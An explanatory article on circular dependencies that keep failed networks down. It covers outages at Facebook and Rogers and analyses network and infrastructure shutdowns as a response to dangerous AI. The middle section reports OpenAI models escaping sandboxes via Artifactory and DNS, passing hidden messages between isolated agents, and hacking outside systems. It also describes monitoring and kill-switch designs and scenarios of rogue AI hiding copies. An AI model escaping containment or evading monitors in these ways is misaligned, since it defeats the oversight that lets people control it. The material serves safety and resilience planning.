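# Circular dependencies that make emergency network shutdowns hard to reverse

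## What makes a network shutdown hard to reverse?

A network shutdown is hard to reverse when the tools for restoring the network run on that same network. If an operator cuts off such a network, by accident or on purpose, remote logins, address lookups and staff passwords stop working, and in some buildings so do the electronic locks on the equipment rooms. Engineers call this a circular dependency, a loop in which A needs B in order to start and B, directly or through others, needs A. *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity* (Eckert and Behringer, 2018), a document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, treats it as an ordinary hazard of running a network. Operators often reach their equipment through the same network that the equipment makes up, and they can easily break that connection accidentally. A deliberate shutdown is worse than most accidents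 because it can simultaneously stop systems that normally fail one at a time. Cutting networks or power to contain a dangerous AI system could be a shutdown of that kind.

### The parts that matter for repair

A router forwards packets of data towards their destination, following the rules in its configuration. One wrong rule can stop traffic across a whole network. The repair may be a single command that restores the old rule, provided someone can get the command to the router.

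Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses can be reached through them. If a network's announcements stop, outsiders have no route to its machines, even if those machines are all still running.

People and programs mostly use names such as example.com, which the Domain Name System (DNS) turns into the numerical addresses that computers use. Looking up a name usually requires a working network because it involves sending a message to another computer.

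The control plane is the set of systems that configure, schedule and start services, while the data plane carries users' traffic. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, traces the terms to routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane creates and distributes the rules for moving them. According to AWS's *Static stability*, control planes are statistically more likely to fail than data planes, and AWS designs its services to carry on in their existing state when a dependency is missing. This design helps services that are already running, but starting a stopped service still requires the control plane.

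Authentication means checking that a person or machine is who it claims to be before granting access. Large organisations tend to centralise this, so one login service can control access to email, servers, routers and doors. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, secures its own infrastructure with its own security products. It acknowledged in 2026 that a network-wide outage affecting those products would remove the pathways for repairing them.

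Out-of-band management is a way to control network equipment without using the network being controlled. The connection often ends at the router's console port, which accepts typed commands even when the router is not forwarding any traffic. A console server is a small device that plugs into console ports and lets an engineer type commands remotely.

### Three obstacles

Three things can keep a network down even after engineers know what went wrong, and all three affected Facebook during its October 2021 outage (Facebook, 2021).

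When systems depend on each other to start, none of them can restart once all are down. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, had a small example involving two systems. Micros deployed the company's services, and Artifactory stored the packaged software that those services start from. Micros had also deployed Artifactory, and it fetched what it needed from Artifactory. Engineers had a starting point for recovery if one system was still running, but Atlassian found that recovery was impossible if both were down, which an outage at a shared supplier could have caused. The company spent six months moving Artifactory to another system, Kubernetes. Kubernetes can now restart Artifactory, which can then restart Micros.

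A circular dependency can delay recovery even when there is a way around it. On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service at OpenAI overloaded the control plane in most of the company's large computing clusters. Engineers had to remove the service, but removing it required the control plane. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, they had identified the cause at 3:16 p.m., and the last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m. They regained access by reducing the load and adding capacity until the control plane responded again. This would not have been possible if the control plane had been off rather than overloaded.

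Slow access is a different problem, in which staff can reach the equipment, but only in person. When the core network of the Canadian carrier Rogers failed in July 2022, the management network failed with it, and Rogers had to send staff to the routers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecommunications regulator, lists the loss of remote access among the reasons the outage lasted so long. Drawing on two decades of running networks, Toonk (2024) reckons in *Navigating Infrastructure Outages* that losing management access stretches an outage from minutes to many hours, even when one command would fix it.

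The last obstacle is a restart surge, in which many devices or services reconnect at the same time and the load crashes systems that have just come back. Rogers limited the rate at which phones could register as its network returned. At OpenAI, some clusters stayed degraded because many services were downloading what they needed at once.

More technicians and shorter drives help with slow access, and a staged restart helps with a surge. These measures don't fix a circular dependency because only something outside the loop can break it.

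### A worked example

Take a company whose network is down because of a wrong router configuration. Each part of the repair has its own requirements:

| To get this | The company needs |
|---|---|
| A working network | A corrected router configuration |
| A corrected router configuration | Remote login, or a person at the router |
| Remote login | The network, DNS and the login service |
| DNS | The network |
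| The login service | DNS and the network |
| A person at the router | The door system |
| The door system | The login service |

Both routes to the router depend on the failed network, though each line looks reasonable on its own. The "or" in the second line looks like a safeguard because the company can send a technician if remote login fails. But the technician needs the door system, which needs the login service, which needs the network.

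In a table of seven lines a careful reader can see this. In a real company, with hundreds or thousands of lines, it takes a procedure:

1. List everything that works with the whole system off.
2. Add every item that can start using only what is already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

Let R₀ be the set of items that work with everything off. Each later set, Rₖ₊₁, contains everything in Rₖ plus every item that has at least one way of starting whose requirements are all in Rₖ. The process stops when Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. Items in the final set are recoverable, and the rest are not. Every round except the last adds at least one item, so a system of n items needs at most n rounds of additions. Items never leave the set, so the order in which engineers consider them cannot change the result.

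If nothing is physically broken and the table lists every requirement, any leftover items must include a circular dependency. Every way of starting a leftover item requires at least one other leftover item. Because the table is finite, following these requirements from item to item eventually leads back to an item already visited. A table can also contain a circular dependency that does no harm, as long as one of the items in the loop has another way to start.

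In the example, R₀ contains none of the seven items and the first round adds nothing, so the procedure stops. The company cannot restart its network, even though it has staff, electric power and undamaged routers.

Now suppose the company has a mechanical key to the equipment room. The key works with everything off, so it belongs in R₀. The first round adds a person at the router, the second the corrected configuration, the third the network, the fourth DNS, the fifth the login service, and the sixth remote login and the door system. The key makes everything in the table recoverable, and the order of the rounds is also a recovery plan. The technician also needs a password stored on the router itself. If the router checks every login centrally, the technician can enter the room but can't log in to the router. Access is still slow, because somebody has to travel.

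With a console server, engineers don't have to make the journey. Suppose the server connects through another carrier's mobile network and accepts a password stored on the device. It then belongs in R₀, the first round adds the corrected configuration, and the second adds the network. The key and this console server are both independent starting points, because each works with the network off and engineers can use it to start other parts.

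Companies with very large systems reason in a similar way. Meta (2022), Facebook's parent company, built a tool to test what each system needs to reach minimal good health from empty hardware, and treats the result as a yes or no. Removing one dependency at a time to see what breaks is more common, but with thousands of possible dependencies there are too many combinations to test. In March 2023, Atlassian staff from 26 teams talked through a similar exercise. They started from what they could count as recoverable and worked outward, covering six and a half imagined days in eight hours. Operators building a new network can also work outward. Eckert and Behringer describe them configuring devices in an expanding ring around the operations centre, because they can reach each device only through the ones they have already set up.

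The procedure depends on an accurate table, and a diagram of normal operation is a poor source for one. Meta found that its map of what systems need for recovery did not match the relationships engineers see when they trace live traffic. Some everyday connections do not belong in the table. Atlassian, for example, separates hard dependencies, which a service cannot operate without, from soft ones such as logging, whose loss only limits the service. The test also does not measure recovery time or load, so a company could pass it and still wait a day for a technician, or have its systems fail again under a surge during restart.

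### When a backup counts

Either of two ordinary decisions can make the console part of the loop again. The first is to have engineers connect to it by a name whose address is held only in DNS. The console then needs DNS, DNS needs the network, the network needs the corrected configuration, and applying that configuration requires the console. The second is to have the console check passwords against the central login service, as security staff may well prefer. That service also needs the network, so the result is the same. In either case, the console is no longer in R₀ and the company has to rely on the key again. Nobody would notice the problem on a normal day, because the console works when the network is up.

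*Out of band best practices* (2025), by the equipment maker Cisco, recommends three measures that close both gaps: fixed addresses on all management equipment, supporting services that are dedicated to the management network or at least reachable within it, and a fallback to a local account when a device cannot reach the service that checks a second login factor. It also advises that remote access to the management network be tied to a central staff directory. If a company followed that advice and kept its only directory on the main network, it would recreate the circular dependency.

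The responder's own equipment also belongs in the table. A fixed address is useful if someone has it on paper, or on a laptop they can log in to without the network. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful*, an essay by a network engineer, cites circular dependencies that Google found in its own recovery tests, including workstations that locked their users out when the authentication servers were unavailable.

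A part may have several alternative ways to start, but each one works only if all its requirements are met. A backup with five requirements outside the loop and one inside it therefore adds nothing to R₀, and neither does a second backup with the same flaw. For example, if a company has three emergency routes that all depend on one login service, it can't use any of them when that service is down.

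A management path described as out-of-band can still fail along with the network it is meant to restore. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), uses the term both for a physically separate management network and for a virtual one that shares physical links with ordinary traffic. The NSA is mainly concerned with keeping intruders away from the equipment, and it accepts the virtual kind as a cheaper, less secure option. The difference matters more for recovery, because a virtual path fails when the links it shares fail. Another company's line can have the same weakness. Xona Partners' list of those affected by the Rogers outage includes telecommunications providers that used Rogers' wireless network to operate their own.

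Eckert and Behringer write that network providers have built physically separate management networks since around the late 1990s, but that many smaller providers and most enterprises can't afford them. Meta makes a related point about software, that it would be impractical for every team to build its own supporting systems to avoid sharing any. The test doesn't require full separation. Systems can share any number of components as long as at least one complete recovery path stays outside the shutdown.

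Keeping recovery tools independent of the systems they restore takes continuing attention, because small changes can add unintended dependencies. Meta found that authorization checks had made some of its emergency tools depend on its web front end, and that a routine programming language upgrade had made recovery tools depend on obscure services.

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Meta in which a circular dependency prevented engineers from undoing a faulty update in the usual way. A summary from the engineering conference @Scale dates what appears to be the same incident to March 2025. Meta runs its services under a scheduler, a control-plane program that starts and stops them. The scheduler keeps its records in a separate data store, and one such store had mistakenly been placed under the control of the scheduler that relied on it.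 The update made the scheduler stop jobs that were running, including the data store, and the scheduler then broke. Engineers needed the scheduler to undo the update, so they used a tool that could start software without a healthy scheduler to launch a temporary copy of it with the faulty code disabled. That copy took over the control plane and restarted the other jobs. The engineers then reversed the update normally, shut down the temporary copy, and later moved the data store under a different scheduler, one level up.

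## What would a response to an AI emergency shut down?

A response to an AI emergency could shut down anything from a single computing job to much of the global internet. OpenAI carried out several of the smaller shutdowns inside its own research systems in 2026. The largest are only proposals, and researchers who have studied them doubt they would work. Larger shutdowns require more organisations to cooperate and take down more unrelated services along with the AI.

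| Cut | Who could order it | What it severs |
|---|---|---|
| One job | A monitoring system or the developer's staff | That job's access to an AI model |
| A computing cluster | The developer | Training and testing on the cluster, or its link to the internet |
| A data centre | The owner, or a government with the power to compel the owner | Everything that runs in the building |
| One operator's network | The operator, or a government able to direct it | The operator's customers, and other companies' services that cross its network |
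| A country's networks | A government, with the cooperation of many operators | Links abroad, or links between parts of the country |
| The global internet | No single body | Most long-distance communication |

### One job

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks all research jobs that use a model, such as training runs and tests, and can stop or pause any of them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if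 it doesn't.

Within 35 seconds of the order, the job can no longer get any output. The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the check is in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

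This cut takes away only the job's model. The network, staff logins and other jobs keep working. But if Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses every request from the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again. This default helps with containment, but it makes every research job on OpenAI's most capable models depend on Control Room. The dependency would become circular if engineers needed one of those jobs to repair Control Room.

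People can take much longer than 35 seconds to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rule the company had adopted by August. For the most serious alerts, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### A model or a cluster

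OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company had also paused internal access to an entire model trained for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to build new tests.

A larger cut followed an incident the same month. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, an outside AI company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models reached the internet through Artifactory, the same package store that Atlassian had to free from a circular dependency. They also wrote files to it so that agents in supposedly separate environments could exchange messages.

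OpenAI responded by pausing any research-cluster run in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. To restart, engineers first restored a more limited and secure way to execute code. They then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, had still not been moved to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

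OpenAI had also paused, for two weeks, some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. A written policy provided a basis for the order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that it had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

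Another pause began on 20 September. An agent working on a search task had exploited a DNS misconfiguration in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after the review began. The 35 seconds that OpenAI now quotes would not include such a delay, because they are counted from the order to stop.

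OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocks. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on one of the most capable models. If companies adopt that rule, fixing the fault will no longer be enough to restart a run.

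OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, made part of the emergency cut permanent. According to 日本時事新聞, the company now trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the cluster blocks traffic to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its own strongest models to look for ways through these barriers.

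The models escaped through ordinary supporting services, Artifactory in July and DNS in September. Engineers often need such services to rebuild a stopped system, so blocking access to them to contain a model may also hinder repairs. OpenAI could at least block that access without anyone else's approval, and the internet outside its clusters kept working.

### A data centre or an operator's network

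In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that governments may need to be able to shut down dangerous AI systems quickly. Most of the paper concerns planned restrictions on AI development, but an appendix covers emergencies, such as an AI running uncontrolled in a data centre or a criminal using an AI for a large cyberattack.

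The authorities would first have to find the computers that the AI is running on, for example by tracing its internet address. They would also try to stop it from spreading, with stronger identity checks at the cloud companies, financial services and online job sites that it might use. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward technically. They see no technological hurdle to data-centre controls such as switches that disable the chips, but they say that controls on consumer computers lack even working prototypes.

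Switching off a building is less precise than stopping a job because it stops every service there, including any management tools or login services that other companies run in it. If copies of the AI have spread to personal computers, even finding them may be effectively impossible. For that case, the appendix lists last resorts for further research, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but says it is unclear whether any would work.

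The paper says little about restoration beyond noting that the designers of a halt must consider how to reverse it once safety is assured. Under one of its plans, governments would monitor computing worldwide after an emergency, and might keep AI chips off altogether or permit only jobs that they could verify. The computers that came back on might therefore be allowed to do much less than before.

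The published proposals focus less on cutting off a single operator. An operator can isolate its network by withdrawing its BGP announcements, or divide the network into segments that can't communicate with each other. The accidental Rogers outage of 2022 suggests how such a shutdown would affect an operator and the companies that rely on it.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone, quickly and worldwide, assuming that a hostile AI is spreading across the globe and a catastrophe is imminent. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, but considers them probably critical to an overall strategy.

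### National and global networks

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, and suggests that they could be combined.

In the routing method, the largest network providers would withdraw their BGP announcements together, making nearly the whole internet unreachable. If only the providers based in the United States did so, they might isolate the country from the rest of the world. A global cut would require control of almost all the large providers at once. Most of them are probably based outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list. Monitoring systems would also detect a change of this size and probably trigger the automatic rollback or filtering that operators built to recover from mistakes, which would counteract the shutdown.

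Another option is to switch off the root servers at the top of the DNS, which direct a lookup to the right part of the system. Twelve organisations operate them, nine headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this may be more achievable than the routing method, though still extremely difficult. It would also take effect slowly, because many computers keep local copies of the information and most lookups would keep working for about a day.

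The physical method is to disconnect internet exchange points, which are buildings where many networks connect to each other, and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. A few of the exchange points carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so disabling those would cause serious disruption. Disconnecting all of them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. Even that would probably slow traffic without stopping it, because satellites and private links between companies would remain. Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the entire internet quickly enough to be useful.

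A capable AI might also get around all three methods by setting up new routes through systems it controls or using numerical addresses instead of DNS. People rely on domain names far more than such an AI would, so a DNS cut might hamper the responders more than the AI. Vermeer assumes that the US government controls the providers and root operators, and cites no law that would allow it to take that control.

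A successful shutdown would contain the AI, but people would still have to remove it from the computers it had reached. Vermeer points out that they would have to coordinate that work without the internet. The paper does not describe how.

It also barely discusses turning the internet back on. Vermeer's discussion of another countermeasure suggests that restoration matters little in such an extreme case. This countermeasure is to release programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. Vermeer considers a switch for turning these programs off afterwards ideal but optional, because recovery might be a secondary concern in such a crisis and because the AI might discover the switch and use it.

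The most destructive option in the paper is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space, which could permanently damage electronics over a wide area. The other cuts leave the equipment intact, so engineers could in principle reconnect it, but after a pulse they might have to replace it. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable because its effect on shielded computers is unknowable without trying it, other nuclear powers could mistake it for an attack, and it could destroy the computing, communications and power that people would need to fight the AI.

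### Quick reset, or hold until verified

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, tries to match the size of the cut to the incident. The framework covers loss of control in a strict sense: an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Response plans are useful only where control can still be regained. For those incidents there are three classes of containment:

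| Class | What the incident justifies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to the level of one data centre | Isolating a system; an automatic kill switch |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks; closing cloud regions |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting power and industrial production |

OpenAI's pauses come closest to Class 0, because the company could carry them out on its own. Network shutdowns belong to Class 1, though Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear. Even a Class 1 response could therefore cut off the networks that engineers use for repairs. A Class 2 response would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, and would need approval at the highest political level.

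Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities should use a class of containment only when the damage from the incident approaches the damage the containment itself would do. The decision to shut down a network therefore depends partly on how hard the network will be to restore. A government that expects its networks back in a day, when circular dependencies will keep them down for two weeks, would underestimate the damage from a shutdown and set the threshold for action too low.

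The framework also separates incidents by cause. In an accidental loss of control, such as when AI systems react to one another faster than people can intervene, nothing is working against the responders. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when measurements pass a safe limit. A circuit breaker should leave systems disconnected if it fails, which is also how Control Room works.

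In an adversarial incident, where the AI is deliberately undermining human control, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe measures, each authorised by more senior officials than the last. The authorities would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because it would return if they relaxed the measures sooner. An AI might, for instance, have hidden copies of itself across many people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it when the restrictions are lifted. This approach requires a recovery system to keep services off, whereas the other requires it to restore them quickly.

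Gruetzemacher's proposal covers restoration in more detail than the other proposals for large cuts described here, but it does not set out a procedure. Systems would restart in a "safe mode" for diagnostics and stay in it until checks were complete. AI data centres might have a special version of this mode. If the authorities had stopped the AI by cutting power alone, they might disable the networks before turning the power back on, to keep the AI contained. Grid operators would then have to work without any of those networks that they normally use.

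Restarting power systems could require two people to prove their identity physically. With the network off, this check would work only if its equipment did not rely on a central login service. Gruetzemacher also names government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as the first things to restore after a severe incident, provided that society has prepared well enough to focus on priorities. These categories are broad, and the paper does not specify the order in which the systems within them must start. It also considers leaving the networks off indefinitely, or replacing the equipment altogether, as the surest ways to remove the AI.

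Gruetzemacher writes that there may need to be rules under which the people who control critical infrastructure go ahead with a Class 2 shutdown without further orders if officials cannot reach them. A Class 1 network cut could also break off that contact, and so trigger a large shutdown that officials did not order. Any such rule would have to distinguish between a loss of contact caused by the AI and one caused by the response.

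### Who would decide

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) examines how senior officials might handle a decision of this size. It reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend a course of action. A decision that goes through a committee like this will take far longer than an automatic halt.

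Two other RAND publications from 2025 deal with preparation. As Gruetzemacher describes them, Somani and colleagues propose an emergency preparedness framework that emphasises readiness within organisations and coordination between them, while Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and outline how to begin. Gruetzemacher adds that the US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for helping society withstand such shocks, but that the public cannot tell whether the department's plans would work if infrastructure failed nationwide.

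Vermeer also favours planning ahead, because without it a government in a crisis would have only the options it could carry out alone. Partners who had already agreed on their roles could make local, regional and national cuts instead of trying to shut down the whole internet. Smaller cuts would also leave networks working outside the affected area, and engineers could use those to begin repairs.

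## Why do engineers lose remote access to the equipment they need to repair?

A failed network can't carry the commands to repair it, so large operators tend to build a second way into their equipment. Facebook's second route failed along with its main network in October 2021. Rogers' management network also went down with its core network in July 2022. In November 2023, the Australian carrier Optus had to send technicians around the country to routers it couldn't restart remotely.

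### Building a second way in

In-band management means managing a router over the same links that carry customers' traffic. In a typical out-of-band setup, the engineer instead connects through another company's network to a modem at the site, which is connected to the console server. The engineer then sees what a technician standing at the router with a laptop would see, including the messages the router prints while it crashes or restarts. Some operators also install power strips that engineers can control over the same connection to switch a frozen router off and on again.

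A large operator may instead build a separate management network. Xona Partners reports that the network Rogers built after its outage has its own core, distribution and access layers, and that engineers can use it for both in-band and out-of-band work. A separate network is also easier to secure, because customers' machines have no connection to it. Console links through outside carriers require less construction, but each one gives intruders another possible way in.

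The link from the site to the outside world can be a leased line, a mobile connection or a satellite terminal. A leased line from another carrier is fast, but it may run through the same underground duct as the operator's own cables. A mobile link needs only a signal and a SIM card, the chip that identifies a device to a mobile network. If the operator is a mobile carrier, the card has to come from a competitor. Satellite links avoid local cables, and Xona Partners suggests them for Rogers' most strategic sites. But satellite traffic normally comes down at a ground station and continues over ordinary cables, so a shutdown that covered the ground station would stop it too.

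The path is one of four things that have to keep working when the main network doesn't. The others are power, names and logins.

Power is easy to overlook because routers in important buildings usually have backup batteries or a generator. A console server plugged into an ordinary wall socket goes off in a power cut while the routers stay on. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC (2025), has collected expert recommendations on resilience, including several on backup power. For sites that can't have their own generator, for example, the experts advise carriers to consider batteries that last through a typical power cut or until a portable generator arrives.

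A console can still depend on the failed network for name lookups or logins, as in the earlier example of the console whose address was only in DNS. A carrier could create this dependency even while following the recommendations on the regulator's list. One is to make core equipment reachable, where appropriate, through a separate physical network or link. Another is to require multi-factor authentication on core devices, which adds a second proof of identity to the password, such as a code sent to a phone. If a mobile carrier adopted both and sent the codes to phones on its own network, its engineers could reach the login screen during an outage but couldn't log in.

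### Facebook, 4 October 2021

A backbone of fibre-optic cable, tens of thousands of miles long, connects Facebook's data centres around the world. The largest data centres store the data and do the heavy computing. Smaller ones connect the backbone to the rest of the internet and house the DNS servers that tell outside computers where to find Facebook.

Facebook's engineers often take part of its backbone network offline to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router. Facebook says that during one of these jobs, a command meant to assess the available capacity took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. The data centres lost contact with each other and with the internet.

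An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their own BGP announcements when they can't reach the data centres, because that normally means there is a fault in their site's connection. This is sensible when one site has a problem, because users' requests go to the next nearest site instead. On 4 October, every site lost its connection to the data centres at once, so all the DNS servers withdrew their announcements and nobody could reach them, even though they were still running.

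Outside observers could follow this in public routing data, and ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021) collects their timings. A burst of route withdrawals began at about 15:40 UTC, and by 15:58 Facebook had stopped announcing the routes to its DNS servers. Announcements resumed at around 21:00, and facebook.com resolved again from 21:20.

For most of the outage, Facebook's engineers could not reach the equipment remotely. Their normal access used the networks that were down, and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate needed DNS, which was also unavailable. The out-of-band network should have solved both problems, but it was down too. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further. Once they could work on the equipment, they confirmed the fault and restored the backbone.

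Engineers brought the services back gradually, and no further system-wide failure followed. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have endangered anything from electrical systems to caches, the stores of frequently used data. The engineers had practised raising the load gradually in "storm" drills, in which Facebook deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Facebook had never run a drill that simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

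Facebook has never explained why its out-of-band access failed, and outside explanations are conjecture. In an analysis published by ThousandEyes, Code BGP, which sells route-monitoring software, wrote that Facebook did not seem to have any out-of-band access, and then listed the lack of it among the root causes. This doesn't fit Facebook's own account, in which the access existed but was down.

Several other explanations would fit, though there is no public evidence for any of them. The out-of-band network might have used the backbone to connect distant sites. It might have had its own cables but relied on DNS to find the consoles, or on a login service in a data centre that nobody could reach. Each fault would need a different fix. Other operators can learn from the outage that an out-of-band network may fail along with the main one, but without knowing the cause, they can't check their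 own for the same flaw.

### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Much more is public about Rogers because the regulator demanded answers and then commissioned an independent review. Rogers was partway through a seven-phase upgrade of its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. It initially rated the upgrade as high-risk, but its scoring method gave credit for earlier successes, so after five uneventful phases the sixth was rated low-risk. Xona Partners found that, because of this rating, staff did not have to run the laboratory tests or get the higher-level approvals that such a change would normally need.

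At 4:43 a.m., Rogers staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core. Without the filter, which had limited the routing information they passed on, these routers sent the core routers more routes than the core had the memory and processing power to handle. The core began to fail within two minutes. Rogers could have limited how many routes a core router would accept, but had not. More than 12 million customers lost service, including mobile, home phone and internet users, businesses and the payment network Interac.

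The management network ran over the same core, so staff working remotely could not get into it. Neither the network operations centre nor other critical sites had a backup link from another carrier. According to Rogers' *Response to RFIs* (2022), filed with the regulator two weeks later, teams had to travel to central locations to get management access. Staff had also lost the virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection they normally used to reach the core equipment, which delayed the start of diagnosis.

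Xona Partners' account gives the following sequence, counted from the deletion of the filter:

| Time elapsed | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The core starts to fail |
| 47 minutes | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 1 hour 17 minutes | Rogers' technology chief contacts counterparts at Bell and TELUS |
| About 2 hours | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers notifies the companies that run the emergency call networks |
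| Nearly 5 hours | Rogers sends rival carriers' SIM cards to remote sites |
| About 14 hours | Engineers identify the cause |
| 15 hours 49 minutes | First recorded return of service to subscribers |
| 19 hours | The staff VPN works again |
| About 26 hours | The outage ends |

Engineers would normally have used the VPN to repair the network, but they had to repair the network before they could use the VPN. It came back more than three hours after the first subscribers regained service.

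Better access would have shortened the outage, though it is hard to know by how much. Staff spent some of the 14 hours on a wrong diagnosis. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the incident team suspected two of them. Technicians first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, rather than the distribution routers that had flooded them. The router manufacturers, whose specialists might have spotted the error, weren't actively involved early on. But Xona Partners also reports that staff initially lacked the error logs from the failed routers. Working console links might have supplied those logs in the first hour.

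### Staff without phones

Rogers' employees used Rogers phones and internet connections, so the outage also made it hard to assemble the people who could fix it. The company had partly foreseen this and agreed in 2015 to exchange SIM cards with its competitors Bell and TELUS, so that each carrier's staff could still communicate if their own network failed.

Accounts differ on how well the scheme worked. Rogers told the regulator that the cards let employees start communicating in the early hours of the outage. Xona Partners found that there were too few cards and that critical staff couldn't communicate effectively in those hours. Both accounts could be true, but of different employees. Cards kept at headquarters would have been little help to technicians at remote sites, and Rogers was still sending people out with supplies late that day. The shortage may also have delayed others' response.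 Rogers said it was late to warn the emergency call networks because its operations centre had no connection.

Bell and TELUS offered to help, but Rogers concluded that it could not move its customers to their networks because it could not reach the subscriber databases it needed to do so. Rogers also doubted that any competitor could absorb more than 10 million extra mobile users at once. Rogers' radio masts kept working while the core network behind them was down, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to another carrier to call 9-1-1. A complete shutdown of Rogers' mobile network might have been better for those callers.

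Independent connections helped parts of Rogers' own business keep running or recover that day. Three of its radio stations in Kitchener were off the air for only 19 minutes before staff activated a backup over another internet connection. In London, Ontario, engineers took until 1:02 p.m. to link the studio to the transmitter through an alternative provider, and in the meantime an MP3 player at the transmitter supplied the audio. Two stations in Tillsonburg had no live programmes until 10:58 p.m. Rogers Bank employees lost the corporate network, the VPN and their phones, but they used other companies' services to log in and monitor the bank's systems, which kept processing card payments. A radio link is far simpler than a national core network, so the times are only a rough guide.

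### What Rogers changed

Rogers' new management network is physically and logically separate from the network that carries customer traffic. At some locations, Rogers has also connected the consoles through other carriers, so engineers should be able to reach that equipment even if every Rogers network is down. The operations centre and other critical sites have backup connections from third parties, and everyone on the incident response and crisis teams can communicate without relying on Rogers. The company also planned to give its crisis teams another way into social media accounts whose second login step needed a device on the Rogers network.

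Automatic rollback is another remedy, and it works without remote access. A router returns to its previous configuration unless an engineer confirms a change within a set time, so it undoes any change that cuts the engineer off. Rogers had not configured automatic rollback on its core or distribution routers in July 2022, but has since introduced it on the core routers. Xona Partners is unsure whether it would have helped with the distribution routers, where the error was. Restoring the filter would have stopped the flood, but it might not have revived core routers that had already crashed.

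Rogers also set limits to protect its routers from overload and decided to build a separate core for its mobile network, which is the more expensive project. *Witness Statement of Ron McKenzie* (McKenzie, 2022), sworn evidence from Rogers' technology chief in a competition case, puts the cost of the separate core at 286 million Canadian dollars, while Xona Partners gives 261 million. According to McKenzie, Rogers' core was already fully redundant, with equipment in different regions and several paths between them, but this could not have prevented the outage at any carrier that ran mobile and other traffic over one core. Spare routers protect against a broken router, but not against a flood of routes that reaches all the routers, including the spares.

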